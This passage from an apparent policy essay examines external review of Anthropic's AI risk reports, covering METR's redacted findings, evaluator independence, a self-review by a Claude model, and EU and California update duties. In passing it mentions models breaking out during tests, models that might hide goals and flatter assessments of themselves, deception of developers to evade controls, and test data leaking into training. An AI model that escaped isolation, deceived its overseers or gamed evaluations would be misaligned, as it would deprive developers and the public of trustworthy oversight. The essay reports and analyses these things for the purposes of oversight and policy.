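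METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts would be particularly useful here, but they can't see the evidence. For instance, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that a trusted auditor can't fully substitute for public evidence. An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor's approval therefore depends on judgement that outsiders can't examine, so the field can't use it to develop standards. The argument seems right for METR's findings on the pace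 of research. It is weaker for simple facts, such as whether a filter was running on a certain date, which one honest reviewer with access can settle.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It says that testing a finished model could not have caught the problems that led to the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research was preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has a stake in the proposal, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

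Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face. METR expects different terms for its future work. The October review did not benefit from the new access, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before the announcement.

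### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Gyges's evidence for the first reason comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

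Anthropic's policy sets conflict-of-interest rules for full external reviews. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and the people they report to also may not live with, or have a family or romantic relationship with, anyone at the company. The policy does not list friendships, shared offices or job offers as conflicts.

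*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies similar gaps in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluators. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. It also can't prevent an evaluator from softening a review in the hope that the company will invite it back.

This last problem is hard to solve because an evaluator needs the company's cooperation to learn anything. Anthropic's policy says that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. But an evaluator with other income can still lose most of its influence if the companies stop giving it access.

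METR's published work is better than Gyges's first objection might suggest. In November it contradicted Anthropic on a commercially sensitive question, a few weeks after receiving access that it presumably wanted to keep. That is evidence of candour, though readers can't see any criticisms that METR dropped. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because METR can tell the public that a threshold has probably been crossed but can't require Anthropic to act.

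Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has somewhat more power. Since 29 April it has been able to require an external review of a risk report, and it approves the reviewers for full external reviews. It had not required a review by the time the August report came out. Zvi thought it should at least require one for the next report. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but that reviewer doesn't assess whether Anthropic's conclusions are correct.

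### The review that Claude wrote

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the misalignment section, and published the result in the August report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model first noted its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and then called the section candid and largely faithful.

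It also made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some of the company's tests had leaked into that data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

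The second criticism is particularly important for a risk rating. A model that has trained on a test may do well because it has learned the expected answers, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The August argument still relied partly on an alignment audit.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report without doing so. The model also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating. Readers would not have learned this from the label "low", and it is useful to know that informed people reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

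The model's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. If a Claude model had hidden goals, it would have a reason to call the assessment faithful, so its praise is unreliable in the situation that readers worry about. Specific criticisms are useful whatever their source because staff can check them, for example by looking up whether the data mechanism failed. The model also had access that METR's October reviewers did not have, because they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could give outside reviewers the model's list of omissions and let them investigate each one.

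### Duties to update in Europe and California

All the reviews so far were voluntary or done under Anthropic's own policy. Developers also have legal duties. In February, Anthropic listed the circumstances that would undermine its sabotage rating, and European Union law comes closest to requiring such a list.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each of these models, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

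The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

| What happens | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
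| A condition listed in the report comes true | Update the Model Report | No specific duty |
| Training, tools or extra computation make the model more capable | Update the report, before release if the developer makes the change deliberately | Publish a new transparency report when releasing a substantially modified model |
| People start to use the model differently | Update the report if the change is material | No specific duty |
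| Tests turn out to be misleading, or much better ones appear | Update the report | No specific duty |
| Something goes wrong | Update the report after a serious incident or near miss that undermines the explanation | Report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Time passes | Update the reports on the most capable models every six months, with some exceptions | Review the framework every year and send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
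| The developer changes its own rules | Record how and why, and tell the AI Office | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days |

The first four European duties apply when assumptions change, and the fifth often will too. California's duties depend mostly on releases, incidents and scheduled dates. However, SB 53 requires a developer's framework to state what would cause the developer to update it. A developer could therefore include triggers tied to its assumptions, but the law doesn't specify what the triggers should be.

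The Code and SB 53 would probably treat Anthropic's missing weapons filters differently. Under the Code, a developer that discovered such a gap in April would have good reason to think the gap had undermined the explanation in its Model Report, and would have to update the report within a reasonable time. Under SB 53, the gap would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly requires that someone has been hurt or that a model has deceived its developer to evade controls. But the European update goes to the AI Office, and the Code requires the developer to publish a summary only where that is necessary to deal with the risk, so the public could still have had to wait until August to learn of the gap.

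California's SB 53 requires developers to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks, which could have helped with the rewritten thresholds. However, Anthropic says in its policy that it addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. If a threshold appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic can presumably rewrite it without giving the justification that SB 53 would otherwise require. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the policy and lacking binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Amodei defended both the separate framework and the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

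The two laws also differ in their penalties. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the break-ins by their models during tests. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover the break-ins.

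An investigation could establish whether either company updated its Model Reports when its assumptions about isolation failed. It would be harder to show that a company should have updated a report earlier, because a developer must update only when it has grounds to believe that something is wrong. Anthropic says it did not know until April that its filters were missing.
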